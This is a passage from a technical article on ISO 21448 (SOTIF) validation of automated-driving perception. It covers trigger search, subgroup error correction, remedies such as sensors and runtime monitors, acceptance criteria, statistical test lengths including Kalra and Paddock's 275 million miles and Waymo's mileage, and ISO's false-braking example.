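Many triggers are combinations of conditions, and there are too many combinations to test them all. The conditions in the BSI stop-sign example have 1,728 combinations. About 20 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of condition levels, such as heavy rain with low light. These tests may still miss a trigger that needs three conditions together, and they are far too few to estimate an error rate.

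Simulation searches can concentrate on dangerous combinations of conditions. For instance, a genetic algorithm generates scenarios, keeps those that come closest to a crash and varies them again. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe several such methods and note that the searches need a lot of computing power and that the results need confirmation outside the simulator.

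*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) gives a formal test for triggering conditions. A simulated scenario qualifies if running it exposes a functional gap that violates a safety constraint at any time before the scenario ends. The violation is written as g < 0. For a car, g could be the distance to the nearest person minus the minimum safe distance.

A computer can apply this test automatically, but the whole scenario then counts as the trigger. If the scene contains a narrow passage, clutter and a hidden pedestrian, the engineer still does not know which of them triggered the error. The framework also describes scenes as objects on a grid of coordinates rather than as detailed images, so it suits problems of space and line of sight better than problems of appearance, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge.

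### Searching test results for weak subgroups

A manufacturer with a large labelled test set can search the model's errors for subgroups with an error rate well above the average, such as partly hidden people in dark coats. Usually, though, the images have no labels for coat colour or concealment.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) add those labels automatically in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. Safety experts first list the attributes that matter in the ODD. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then assigns the attributes to each object. Finally, a search algorithm ranks single attributes and pairs by error rate and size.

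Wrong labels can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 30% of people in dark coats and 5% of everyone else. If 40% of those labelled "dark coat" are wearing something else, the measured error rate for that group is only 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. The researchers correct for this with

true error = (e₁b − e₀(1 − a)) / (a + b − 1)

Here e₁ and e₀ are the measured error rates of the people with and without the label, and a and b are the shares of each group that CLIP labelled correctly. With a = 0.60, b = 0.95, e₁ = 20% and e₀ = 6.25%, the formula recovers the true error rate of 30%. The researchers estimated the label quality by checking only 60 samples per attribute, so a value such as 0.60 is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

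The method was tested on 202,599 celebrity portraits, which already had reliable labels to compare against. An image classifier correctly recognised that the picture showed a person in 94.4% of cases. The seven weakest subgroups that the method found all involved hats.

| Subgroup | Measured error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hats | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| People with hats and no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

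The correction brought the estimate for women much closer to the true value but made the estimate for people without beards too high. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable when deciding what to investigate, but an inflated estimate could still lead the team to work on the wrong weakness.

They also tried three methods that group similar errors without a list of attributes. The groups overlapped little with the truly weakest subgroups, and one method put 64% of the classifier's misses into its top group, making that group too broad to guide a repair. Such methods could find a weakness nobody thought of, whereas the new method can find a problem with coat colour only if coat colour is on the list.

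CLIP labels portraits more accurately than pedestrians in street scenes, where poor light, unusual poses and objects that hide part of the body make labelling harder. A pedestrian detector is also less accurate on such images, so its errors are likely to coincide with wrong labels. The simplified correction assumes that they do not, so it may be least accurate for the subgroups that matter most.

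### Hard scenes and unfamiliar inputs

Some datasets contain scenes chosen because they are difficult. PeSOTIF, by Peng and colleagues, covers different weather, seasons and times of day, and includes conditions that can severely degrade perception. A model's failures on these scenes can help engineers choose which triggers to investigate. Because the scenes are unusually hard, the error rate is a poor estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary driving. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the dataset may not cover all rare traffic scenarios.

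Out-of-distribution detection checks for inputs that differ from the training data. During development it can reveal gaps in the dataset, and in the car it can trigger a fallback. Patel and colleagues note that it needs carefully tuned thresholds and depends on the quality of the training data. Unusual inputs are also not necessarily dangerous. The method may flag a bus with a strange paint scheme that the perception system detects easily, and fail to flag a person in a dark coat whom the system is likely to miss.

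Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023, selected from 1,014 search results. They found too little research on human factors and no unified criteria for evaluating safety measures. Without shared criteria, it is hard to choose between the search methods, such as an STPA with 18 triggers and a subgroup search with seven weak groups. A useful comparison would apply both to the same car and count how many confirmed triggers each found for the same effort.

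### Confirming a suspected trigger

All these methods produce suspects. To confirm one, engineers change only the suspected condition and measure whether the error rate changes. A driving log rarely allows this directly because conditions tend to occur together. Suppose a region has mostly wet roads at night and dry roads by day, and the log contains these misses:

| | Day | Night | Day and night |
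|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 55 of 5,500 (1%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 65 of 6,500 (1%) |
| Wet road | 25 of 500 (5%) | 150 of 3,000 (5%) | 175 of 3,500 (5%) |
| Dry and wet | 80 of 6,000 (1.3%) | 160 of 4,000 (4%) | 240 of 10,000 (2.4%) |

Wet roads, rather than darkness, probably explain why the model misses three times as many pedestrians at night as by day. On wet roads, the miss rate is the same by day and at night, and the same is true on dry roads. Collecting more images of dry roads at night would therefore probably not reduce the misses. If the log contained no dry nights and no wet days, no statistical method could separate the effects of darkness and wet roads, and the engineers would need a staged test.

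Engineers could place a dummy on a closed road at night and drive past it 200 times when the road is dry and 200 times when it is wet, pairing each dry run with a wet one. Suppose the model misses the dummy in both runs of six pairs, only in the wet run of 14 pairs and only in the dry run of four. The miss rate is then 10% on the wet road and 5% on the dry one. If water made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to four would occur in about 3% of such experiments.

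The staged test also separates the effect of the wet surface from the effects of other things that change when it rains. People put up hoods, carry umbrellas and walk faster, and any of these could cause the model's errors. If wetting the road doesn't affect how well the model detects the dummy, the next step is to test these other changes.

Changing one condition at a time can still miss an error that needs a combination of conditions. If the model fails only when the road is both wet and dark, an engineer who starts with a dry road in daylight and changes one condition will find nothing. Starting from the scene that failed and removing one condition at a time works better. If drying the road and lighting it each fix the error on their own, the trigger is the combination.

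Edited images are cheaper than staged tests, but the editing can cause errors. A model may react to the texture of artificial rain rather than to the rain it represents. Testers can check for this by running the dry images through the same software with the rain set to zero. If the errors still increase, the software is at least partly responsible.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that finding the triggering conditions is always possible or necessary. A model may miss an object because of its surroundings, or because of something in the scene's general appearance that nobody can put into words. It may also be impossible to make an image that differs in only one respect. They propose dividing the expected conditions into groups and measuring the rate of dangerous error patterns in each. These rates can support a claim that the risk is acceptable, even if no individual error has been explained.

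Their argument is sound for estimating risk, but fixing an error usually requires knowing its cause. The classifier that performed poorly on pictures with hats often labelled them "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object. Its training labels overlapped in this way too, with similar pictures of people assigned to different classes. Adding more pictures of hats with equally inconsistent labels might not have helped.

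### Choosing a remedy

Clause 8 covers improvements to components, restrictions on the function and other measures, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on controlling and mitigating failures in AI systems. The main options differ in which errors they can remove:

| Remedy | What it can remove | Main cost | How it fails |
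|---|---|---|---|
| More or better data | Weaknesses caused by gaps or wrong labels | Collection, labelling, retraining and repeated tests | Performance drops elsewhere, or the image lacks the necessary information |
| Another sensor | Errors caused by one sensor's physical limits | Hardware, calibration and computing power | The same condition affects both sensors |
| Runtime monitor | The effect of errors it recognises in time | Computing power and false alarms | It has the same blind spot as the model |
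| Narrower ODD | Exposure to the triggering condition | The function is available less often | The car does not notice that it has left the ODD |
| Handover to the driver | The effect of conditions that develop slowly | Warning time and the driver's readiness | The driver is too late, inattentive or absent |

Developers can add real images of the trigger to the training data or make artificial variations of existing images. Sämann and colleagues also suggest changing the training objective so that it gives more weight to pedestrians along the car's path. Either change produces a new model, so the team has to repeat its earlier tests as well as the test for the trigger. Reducing the miss rate on wet roads from 10% to 2% isn't worthwhile if the rate on dry roads, which are far more common, rises from 1% to 2%.

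A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* quotes passages indicating that ISO 21448 distinguishes single-point from multiple-point functional insufficiencies, and that the validation target can be lower for multiple-point ones, subject to considerations of independence. A team that adds a lidar therefore has to test it in the conditions where the camera fails before claiming the lower target. The software that combines the sensors' outputs also has to accept a pedestrian detection that comes only from the lidar.

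A **runtime monitor** checks the model's inputs or outputs while the car is driving. The example detector described earlier completely missed the pedestrian in 41 of every 10,000 encounters. If a monitor recognised 95% of those misses and raised a false alarm in 1% of the other encounters, it would catch 39 misses and produce about 100 false alarms, so fewer than three in ten alarms would be real. If every alarm caused hard braking, the monitor could create a new risk of rear-end collisions.

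Now suppose the monitor judges familiarity from the same internal features as the detector. When a dark coat blends into a dark hedge, the image looks like an ordinary picture of a hedge, so the monitor is unlikely to raise an alarm. It catches almost none of the 41 misses, yet its overall accuracy falls only from 99.0% to 98.6%. Developers should therefore report, for each known trigger, the share of dangerous misses that a monitor catches.

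A monitor that uses the detector's confidence scores has a related problem, because a missed pedestrian may produce no detection and therefore no score to check. Sämann and colleagues recommend calibration, which adjusts confidence scores to match how often the model is right. This helps with doubtful detections but cannot recover an object the model never detected.

A second network can also act as a monitor, but it is a weak check if its training was similar to the first network's. Gottschalk and colleagues measured the error correlation between letter classifiers trained on the same data. Their result suggests that the second network would correctly classify only about a quarter of the letters that the first got wrong. It could catch a few more errors if both networks were wrong but gave different answers. Road systems may do better or worse.

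If the model fails on wet roads at night, the manufacturer can narrow the ODD by switching the function off in those conditions or reducing the car's speed. In the earlier braking example, slowing from 50 km/h to 30 km/h raises the number of consecutive images in which the car can miss a pedestrian and still brake in time from 18 to 42. The extra images help little if the model misses the pedestrian in all of them.

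The restriction works only if the car can recognise the excluded conditions. Patel and colleagues describe a framework by Yu and colleagues that monitors weather, road conditions and vehicle behaviour. It had not been tested in real-world driving, and it depends on accurate sensor data. Glare that hides a pedestrian in a camera image may also make it hard to tell from that image whether the road is wet. A rain sensor, a map or a weather service is a better source for recognising the excluded conditions because it does not depend on the same image.

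ISO's 2021 draft defines a fallback-ready user as someone who can take over within a time that suits what they were doing. Handing over to the driver works when fog thickens over several minutes, but not when a pedestrian comes into view 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car covers that distance in 2.9 seconds, and it would travel 139 m if the driver needed ten seconds to take over. The system therefore has to request a handover when it recognises the triggering condition, long before it fails to detect anyone.

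A tracker can also limit the effect of an error without changing the detector. In the MoSAFE test, the tracker's nine-frame memory raised the number of tolerable misses from seven to 16. A longer memory would tolerate more, but the car would also take longer to stop reacting to objects that have gone. The memory does not help if the detector has never detected the pedestrian.

### When to stop or redesign

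According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, engineers using ISO 21448 do not need to analyse the causes of a hazard in the lowest class for severity or controllability, because the standard already treats its risk as reasonable. For other hazards, engineers need a limit on the rate of dangerous errors, which they should set before testing. They can then add up the known triggers' contributions to this rate, weighting each trigger by how often it occurs, as with the operational profile.

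Suppose the limit is one dangerous miss per million kilometres, and the team has confirmed three triggers whose encounters do not overlap:

| Trigger | Encounters per million km | Probability of a dangerous miss | Dangerous misses per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat at night | 500 | 1 in 250 | 2.0 |
| Wet road at night | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Low sun | 200 | 1 in 500 | 0.4 |

The total of 2.9 is above the limit, so the team has to change the system. Removing the wet-road and low-sun errors completely would still leave a rate of 2.0, so the team has to address the misses caused by the dark coat first. If another sensor reduces the probability of such a miss to 1 in 10,000, the total falls to 0.95. This is just below the limit but leaves almost no room for measurement error or unlisted triggers, so the team would be wise to keep reducing the rate.

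The loop can end when the total stays below the limit with a margin for both, and when repeated tests show that the latest change has not made another trigger worse. The known scenarios then move to verification and validation. Werling and colleagues criticize ISO 21448 for being vague about how to derive component limits from vehicle limits. This matters because a team that sets its limit too high will stop too early.

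Sometimes the manufacturer has to change the sensors, restrict the ODD or give up the function instead of training the model again. If people cannot find the pedestrian in the recorded image either, the camera may not have captured enough information, and more images from the same camera are unlikely to help. More data is also unlikely to help if two or three rounds of it have left the error rate unchanged, or if each fix produces errors under another condition.

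## Setting an acceptable risk and testing against it

The limit of one dangerous miss per million kilometres in the trigger example was an assumption. In a real project, engineers have to derive the limit from an acceptance criterion, which the 2021 draft of ISO 21448 defines as a criterion "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". This criterion can be a number, such as one accident per so many kilometres, or a comparison. For example, engineers might accept an unwanted steering movement from a lane-keeping assistant if it disturbs the car's path no more than a gust of side wind, which drivers can control.

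An acceptance criterion does not depend on any test method. To test against it, engineers derive a validation target, such as the distance a car has to drive without braking unnecessarily. One criterion can have several validation targets.

### Choosing the criterion

ISO 21448 lists several principles for setting the criterion, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. One of these, a positive risk balance, requires a function to prevent more harm than it causes. For an automated car, this usually means a comparison with human drivers, which assumes that the human figures cover the same roads, weather and kinds of crash, and that the average driver is the right standard. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, cites official figures that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United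 States. Leaving those crashes out would lower the benchmark from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to roughly 0.64, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than a sober one.

Another principle is that a new system should be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one (in French, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or GAMAB). This assumes that people accept the existing system's risk, that somebody has measured it, and that both systems do the same job. The last assumption fails when a Level 3 car replaces a Level 2 car, because the Level 2 car's safety record depends on a driver who corrects its mistakes. Even so, a draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggested a similar amount of road testing for both levels.

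Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), developers keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth. The principle sets no numerical risk limit in advance. It assumes developers know which measures are available and can weigh money against injuries. A car that satisfies the principle today might fail it in five years if a second lidar costs less by then.

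All three can hide a high risk to a few people behind a low average. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that ISO 21448 also requires that there be no known scenario that exposes particular groups of road users to unreasonable risk. The detector that completely misses 82% of people in dark coats against dark hedges would probably violate this condition, even if the car rarely meets them.

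### From every input to a measured rate

Suppose a team decides that its detector may completely miss at most 0.5% of pedestrians. Burton shows how such a figure can stand in for a demand that the system always behave safely. The original demand covers every input:

for every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

I is the set of possible inputs, and M(i) is the machine learning system's output for input i. Whenever the assumptions A hold, the guarantees G must also hold. For example, if a pedestrian is within 50 m and at least half visible, the system must report her position to within 1 m.

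Nobody can prove this for every input that a street can produce, so Burton replaces it with a probability over the ODD:

(Σ P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold) / (Σ P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of input i. The fraction is the probability that the system keeps its guarantees when the assumptions hold, and the acceptance criterion AC is the lowest acceptable value, here 99.5%. Burton's criterion sets a minimum success rate, unlike ISO's examples, which limit the rate of harm.

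Because nobody knows P(i) exactly for a public road, Burton substitutes a measured failure rate:

λ = (number of tested inputs where A holds and G fails) / (number of tested inputs where A holds)

The system passes if 1 − λ > AC. The result depends on how closely the test set matches the operational profile. The detector from the ten-frame example scores about 99.6% and passes if 0.5% of the test encounters involve a dark coat against a dark hedge, but it scores about 99.2% and fails if 1% do.

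A success rate is only one possible measurement. More generally, engineers calculate some value E from a test sample S and the system M, and compare it with a validation target VT:

E(S, M) ≥ VT

E could also measure how much artificial haze the model tolerates. Burton expects that measuring the failure rate directly will usually not be enough, and that a convincing argument will need other evidence about the model's weaknesses.

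The measured failure rate can also be low by luck. A system that fails in 1% of encounters has a 37% chance of completing 100 of them without a failure. The team would then measure λ = 0, which satisfies any criterion below 100%. Burton points out that the estimate must be more precise as the tolerated failure rate falls. Engineers can ensure this by fixing a confidence level and calculating how long the test must run.

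### How long a test without failures has to be

Suppose failures occur independently and at a constant rate of r per hour. The number of failures in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. The probability of no failures is

P(no failures) = e^(−rT)

Let r be the highest acceptable rate. At 95% confidence, a system that fails at exactly this rate may pass by luck at most 5% of the time, so e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

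T ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

The 95% describes the test, so a pass does not mean that the car has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. To calculate that probability, engineers have to choose a prior, which states how plausible they considered each failure rate before the test. If they considered all rates equally plausible, the required test length is still 3.0 / r. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near zero, reduces it to about 1.9 / r. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* recommends treating all rates as equally plausible, because changing the prior alone does not justify a shorter test.

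Engineers can allow for some failures, but the test becomes longer:

| Failures allowed | Test length at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / r |
| 1 | 4.7 / r |
| 2 | 6.3 / r |

Testers have to choose how many failures they will allow before they start. If they plan to allow none but extend the test to 4.7 / r after observing one, a system whose true failure rate is exactly the acceptable limit, r, has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

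A car also has to be much better than the criterion to pass reliably. If it fails at half the acceptable rate, it still has a 78% chance of at least one failure during a test of length 3.0 / r. At a tenth of the acceptable rate, the chance is 26%.

### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to miles. If R is the probability that a car completes a mile without a failure and C is the confidence level, the car has to drive

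n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a failure. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are easier to test for because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that manufacturers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's,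 had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

Waymo has since published city totals that add up to 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026. Alphabet's chief executive said the company had passed 300 million by late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

Kalra and Paddock's standard requires 275 million miles without a death, so reaching that distance is not enough on its own. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58. If one of those crashes had killed one person, the required distance would be about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a French news report, notes that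 Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Even allowing for chance in a count of three, the rate would be about 87% below the human benchmark at 95% confidence, if the benchmark is right. Waymo calculates the benchmark itself from its human crash figures for surface streets, which exclude freeways. Clubic reports a 32% correction for injury crashes not reported to the police.

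An independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles also favours Waymo. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers in the same areas and years, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

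Kalra and Paddock's national benchmark fits Waymo's city driving less well because it includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, warns against comparing low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving.

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which requires the software to stay the same. Waymo's miles span several years, during which it has changed its cars. It drove about 50 million of those miles in the three months to the end of June 2026. If nobody died in those three months, that mileage alone would show only that the death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, which is about 5.5 times the human rate.

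A software change also may not remove the error it was meant to fix. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an opinion piece by a transport campaigner, Hatlestad (2026) writes that Waymo withdrew from freeways in May 2026 after its cars had repeatedly entered closed construction zones. Hatlestad reports that three cars still drove into a closure on US 101 after the fix, and that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November. Millions of safe miles on city streets provide almost no evidence about how a car handles a freeway construction zone.

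### Testing one condition at a time

A limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour requires 3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million failure-free hours. With 1,000 test cars driving ten hours a day, this would take more than eight years. Engineers can make the task more manageable by splitting the rate into two factors:

failures per hour = (trigger encounters per hour) × (probability of failure per encounter)

Suppose only one trigger can cause the failure, and it arises once in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ times an hour. To stay within the limit of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, the car may fail in at most 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³ of these encounters. The validation target is then 3.0 / 10⁻³ = 3,000 encounters without a failure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* traces the method to Vaicenavicius and colleagues and reports that ISO adopted it in annex C of ISO 21448.

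Staging the encounters accounts for all the time saved. Cars driving in ordinary traffic would still need about 30 million hours to meet 3,000 of them. A team that stages ten an hour on a test track needs only 300 hours, but it has to show that the staged encounters are as varied and difficult as the real ones.

The calculation assumes the team knows the exposure, meaning how often the trigger arises. If it arises once in 2,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, the same 3,000 encounters show only that the failure rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is five times the limit.

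The team also has to allow for error in measuring the exposure. Suppose it finds 100 encounters in a million hours of driving logs. The allowed chances of error for the two factors add up, so 95% confidence overall requires, for example, 97.5% confidence in each. At that level, the trigger could arise up to about 122 times in a million hours, and the validation target rises from 3,000 encounters to about 4,500.

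The other assumption is that the list of triggers is complete. If an unlisted trigger arises once in 100,000 hours and the car fails every time, it adds 10⁻⁵ failures an hour. That is 100 times the limit, and none of the 3,000 encounters would reveal it.

When a team knows of several triggers, the amount of testing depends on how it divides the permitted failures among them. Suppose there are ten triggers, and each occurs once in 10,000 hours. If the team allots a tenth of the permitted failures to each trigger, it needs 30,000 failure-free encounters with each, or 300,000 in total. If it sets one limit for all ten together and tests them in the proportions in which they occur on the road, it needs 30,000 failure-free encounters in total.

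Teams can also shorten road tests by driving where triggers are common and giving each failure less weight to correct for the unusual route. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no study that used difficult routes to justify a specific reduction in test distance. It also reviewed other ways to shorten road tests, including simulation, and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could replace road tests entirely.

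### ISO's false-braking example

Annex C of ISO 21448 contains a worked example about emergency braking that activates for no reason. The annex is in the paid text, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* and Putze and colleagues describe its main steps:

1. Sudden braking can cause a collision from behind. Drivers cannot always prevent this, and it can injure people, so the hazard needs an acceptance criterion.
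2. The system may brake falsely no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is B = M / A, where M is the distance all vehicles drive in a year and A is the annual number of rear-end collisions.
3. To be cautious, engineers use a high estimate of M and a low estimate of A, and can add a safety factor. Another factor allows for human rear-end collisions that followed justified braking.
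4. They convert the resulting rate into a distance that the car has to drive without a single false activation.

Suppose the vehicles in a country drive 600 billion km a year and have 60,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 10 million km. With a safety factor of two, the acceptable rate of false braking is once every 20 million km. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets this rate requires 60 million km of driving without false braking.

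The benchmark is strict in that most false braking does not cause a collision. But it is also lenient, because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision that human drivers would have. A system that caused as many collisions as human drivers do would therefore cause more than it prevented, making the roads more dangerous.

ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* gives the confidence in ISO's example as 67% and the test distance needed for 99% as 4.6 times as long. That factor matches a starting confidence of 63%; from 67%, it would be about 4.2. Both levels are low for a safety test, because a system exactly at the risk limit would pass about one time in three.

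The annex also shows how to shorten the test by considering what happens after the car brakes:

R_HB = A_H / (P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C))

A_H is the acceptable rate of harm, and R_HB is the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour, in this case false braking. The three probabilities are the chances that the car is in a situation where braking can cause harm, that the people involved fail to control it, and that the resulting injury is severe enough to count.

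Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of false activations, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and half the collisions injure someone. One false activation in 100 then causes an injury. If the criterion is one injury per 20 million km, the car may brake falsely once every 200,000 km, and the required test distance falls from 60 million km to 600,000 km. This hundredfold reduction depends on the three probabilities, so errors in them matter a great deal.

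### Putze and colleagues' objections

Putze and colleagues find three faults in this formula. One is that it leaves out some dependencies between the probabilities. For instance, whether the driver behind can avoid a collision depends on how hard the car in front brakes, but P(C|E) does not include the front car's behaviour. A figure based on ordinary braking would understate the danger of a full emergency stop.

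The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several may cause the same injury. If the acceptable rate is one injury per 20 million km and developers allow false braking and late braking to each cause injuries at that rate, the car can cause twice the acceptable number of injuries.

Finally, ISO's example takes the three probabilities from field data, as if they were the same for every system. Putze and colleagues consider the case of ice falling from a truck. A car that works only in traffic jams, or whose routes favour motorways, may spend more time behind trucks than other cars do, so its exposure to falling ice depends partly on its design and route planning.

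They propose an upper limit that includes the missing dependencies and adds up the different causes:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm. The sum runs over every known combination that can lead to the harm. Like the per-condition calculation, it relies on the developers having found all of them.

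The correction is sound, but it requires a lot of data. The STPA of a Level 4 car found 18 triggering conditions for two dangerous behaviours. If every combination could lead to five kinds of hazardous event, the sum would need more than 400 separate probabilities. Putze and colleagues leave how to obtain and validate these probabilities to future research.

They also object to the wording of ISO 21448. The standard uses "hazardous behaviour" to define triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies but never defines the term, which leaves even SOTIF without a clear definition. It also applies acceptance criteria to harm in some places and to hazards or behaviours in others. In the braking example, the same limit differs in strictness by a factor of 100 depending on whether it applies to injuries or false activations.

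Putze and colleagues also point out that the requirements in clauses 6, 7 and 9 of ISO 21448 do not oblige developers to quantify risk, so a purely qualitative assessment can comply. This gives assessors considerable discretion, and their judgement has legal weight. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in the standard, and German rules accept compliance with it as evidence of a state-of-the-art safety assessment. Requiring numbers would help only if developers also had to justify the probabilities behind them.

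### What survives a retrained model

Suppose the team completes its 3,000 encounters and then retrains the model. Splitting the risk into separate probabilities allows the team to keep some of its evidence:

| Evidence | Value after retraining |
|---|---|
| How often a trigger arises | Still useful if the car uses the same roads in the same way |
| How often an error leads to injury | Still useful if the car reacts to the error in the same way |
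| Sensor recordings | Still useful as test inputs if the sensors have not changed |
| Failure rate in trigger encounters | The team has to measure it again |
| Failure-free hours | Direct evidence only about the old model |

If the team recorded the 3,000 encounters, it can replay them through the new model without driving again. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes a similar proposal for emergency braking, in which engineers run the current software on recordings from earlier vehicles. The engineers have to show that the old recordings represent what the new system will encounter, and how to show this is still an open problem.

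Replay works for testing the perception model because the model's output does not change the recorded images. Replay is less suitable for testing the whole car. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the car is in a different place a second later, and the recording no longer shows what its cameras would see.

The recordings also lose their value as a test if the team uses them to improve the model. A model trained on the 3,000 encounters, or chosen from 20 candidates because it did best on them, may pass without handling new encounters any better. The team therefore needs to reserve a set of encounters for the final test, and has to replace the set if the results influence the next version.

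Comparing the old and new models on the same recordings can reveal new errors:

P(new model fails) ≤ P(old model fails) + P(new model fails where the old one succeeded)

This comparison cannot show that the old result holds for the new model at very low failure rates. If the team replays a million hours of ordinary driving and finds no new failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the second term is 3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is 30 times the total limit of 10⁻⁷. Replaying 3,000 recorded encounters with the trigger is more useful, but only for that trigger.

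ISO 21448 also allows developers to use "knowledge from prior vehicle programmes" to reduce testing. In a Bayesian calculation, they could count a fraction of the old model's failure-free hours. For example, if they count half of 20 million old hours, the new model needs another 20 million to reach the required 30 million. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* finds no standard method for choosing that fraction and warns that even small software changes can alter behaviour significantly. If it turns out that none of the old hours should have counted, the 20 million new hours still support a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour. If the developers had counted all the old hours, the new model would have driven only 10 million, which support a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷.

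## Estimating the risk from scenarios nobody has foreseen

Staged encounters test only the triggers that engineers have listed. In the example with a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, one unlisted trigger raised the rate to 100 times the limit, and 3,000 staged encounters without a failure did not reveal it. ISO 21448 has a separate clause for scenarios that nobody has listed.

### The four scenario areas

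ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in a light coat at noon | Area 2: a dark coat at night, which tests have confirmed as a trigger |
| Unknown | Area 4: an oddly painted bus that nobody has tested and the model detects easily | Area 3: a coat pattern that nobody has tested and the model mistakes for a hedge |

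*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes finding a hazard as moving it from area 3 to area 2, and reducing its effect as moving it from area 2 to area 1.

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024). Removing 1,000 very rare scenarios from area 3 may reduce the risk less than removing one common scenario.

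Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios. Its text is paywalled, but Reichenbächer and colleagues quote its objective. Developers must show "with sufficient confidence" that unknown hazardous scenarios leave no more risk than the acceptance criteria allow, and their tests as a whole must represent the possible scenarios. The clause recommends exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. A 2023 literature review, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the residual risk but finds no figures for the permitted number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

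ISO called the clause "Evaluation of unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3)" in its 2021 draft and shortened this to "Evaluation of unknown scenarios" in the published standard. The shorter title suits the task better, because a team can't tell whether a scenario is hazardous before finding it.

### Unknown situations and unknown effects

A scenario can be unknown because nobody imagined the situation. Engineers in a country without kangaroos, for example, may never think of an animal that hops. Familiar situations can also be unknown scenarios if nobody knew how they would affect the model. Everyone on the team has seen a person in a dark coat in front of a hedge, but nobody expected the detector to miss that person.

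Many cases fall between the two. Philip Koopman asks in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. Each part of that scene is ordinary, but the combination is rare.

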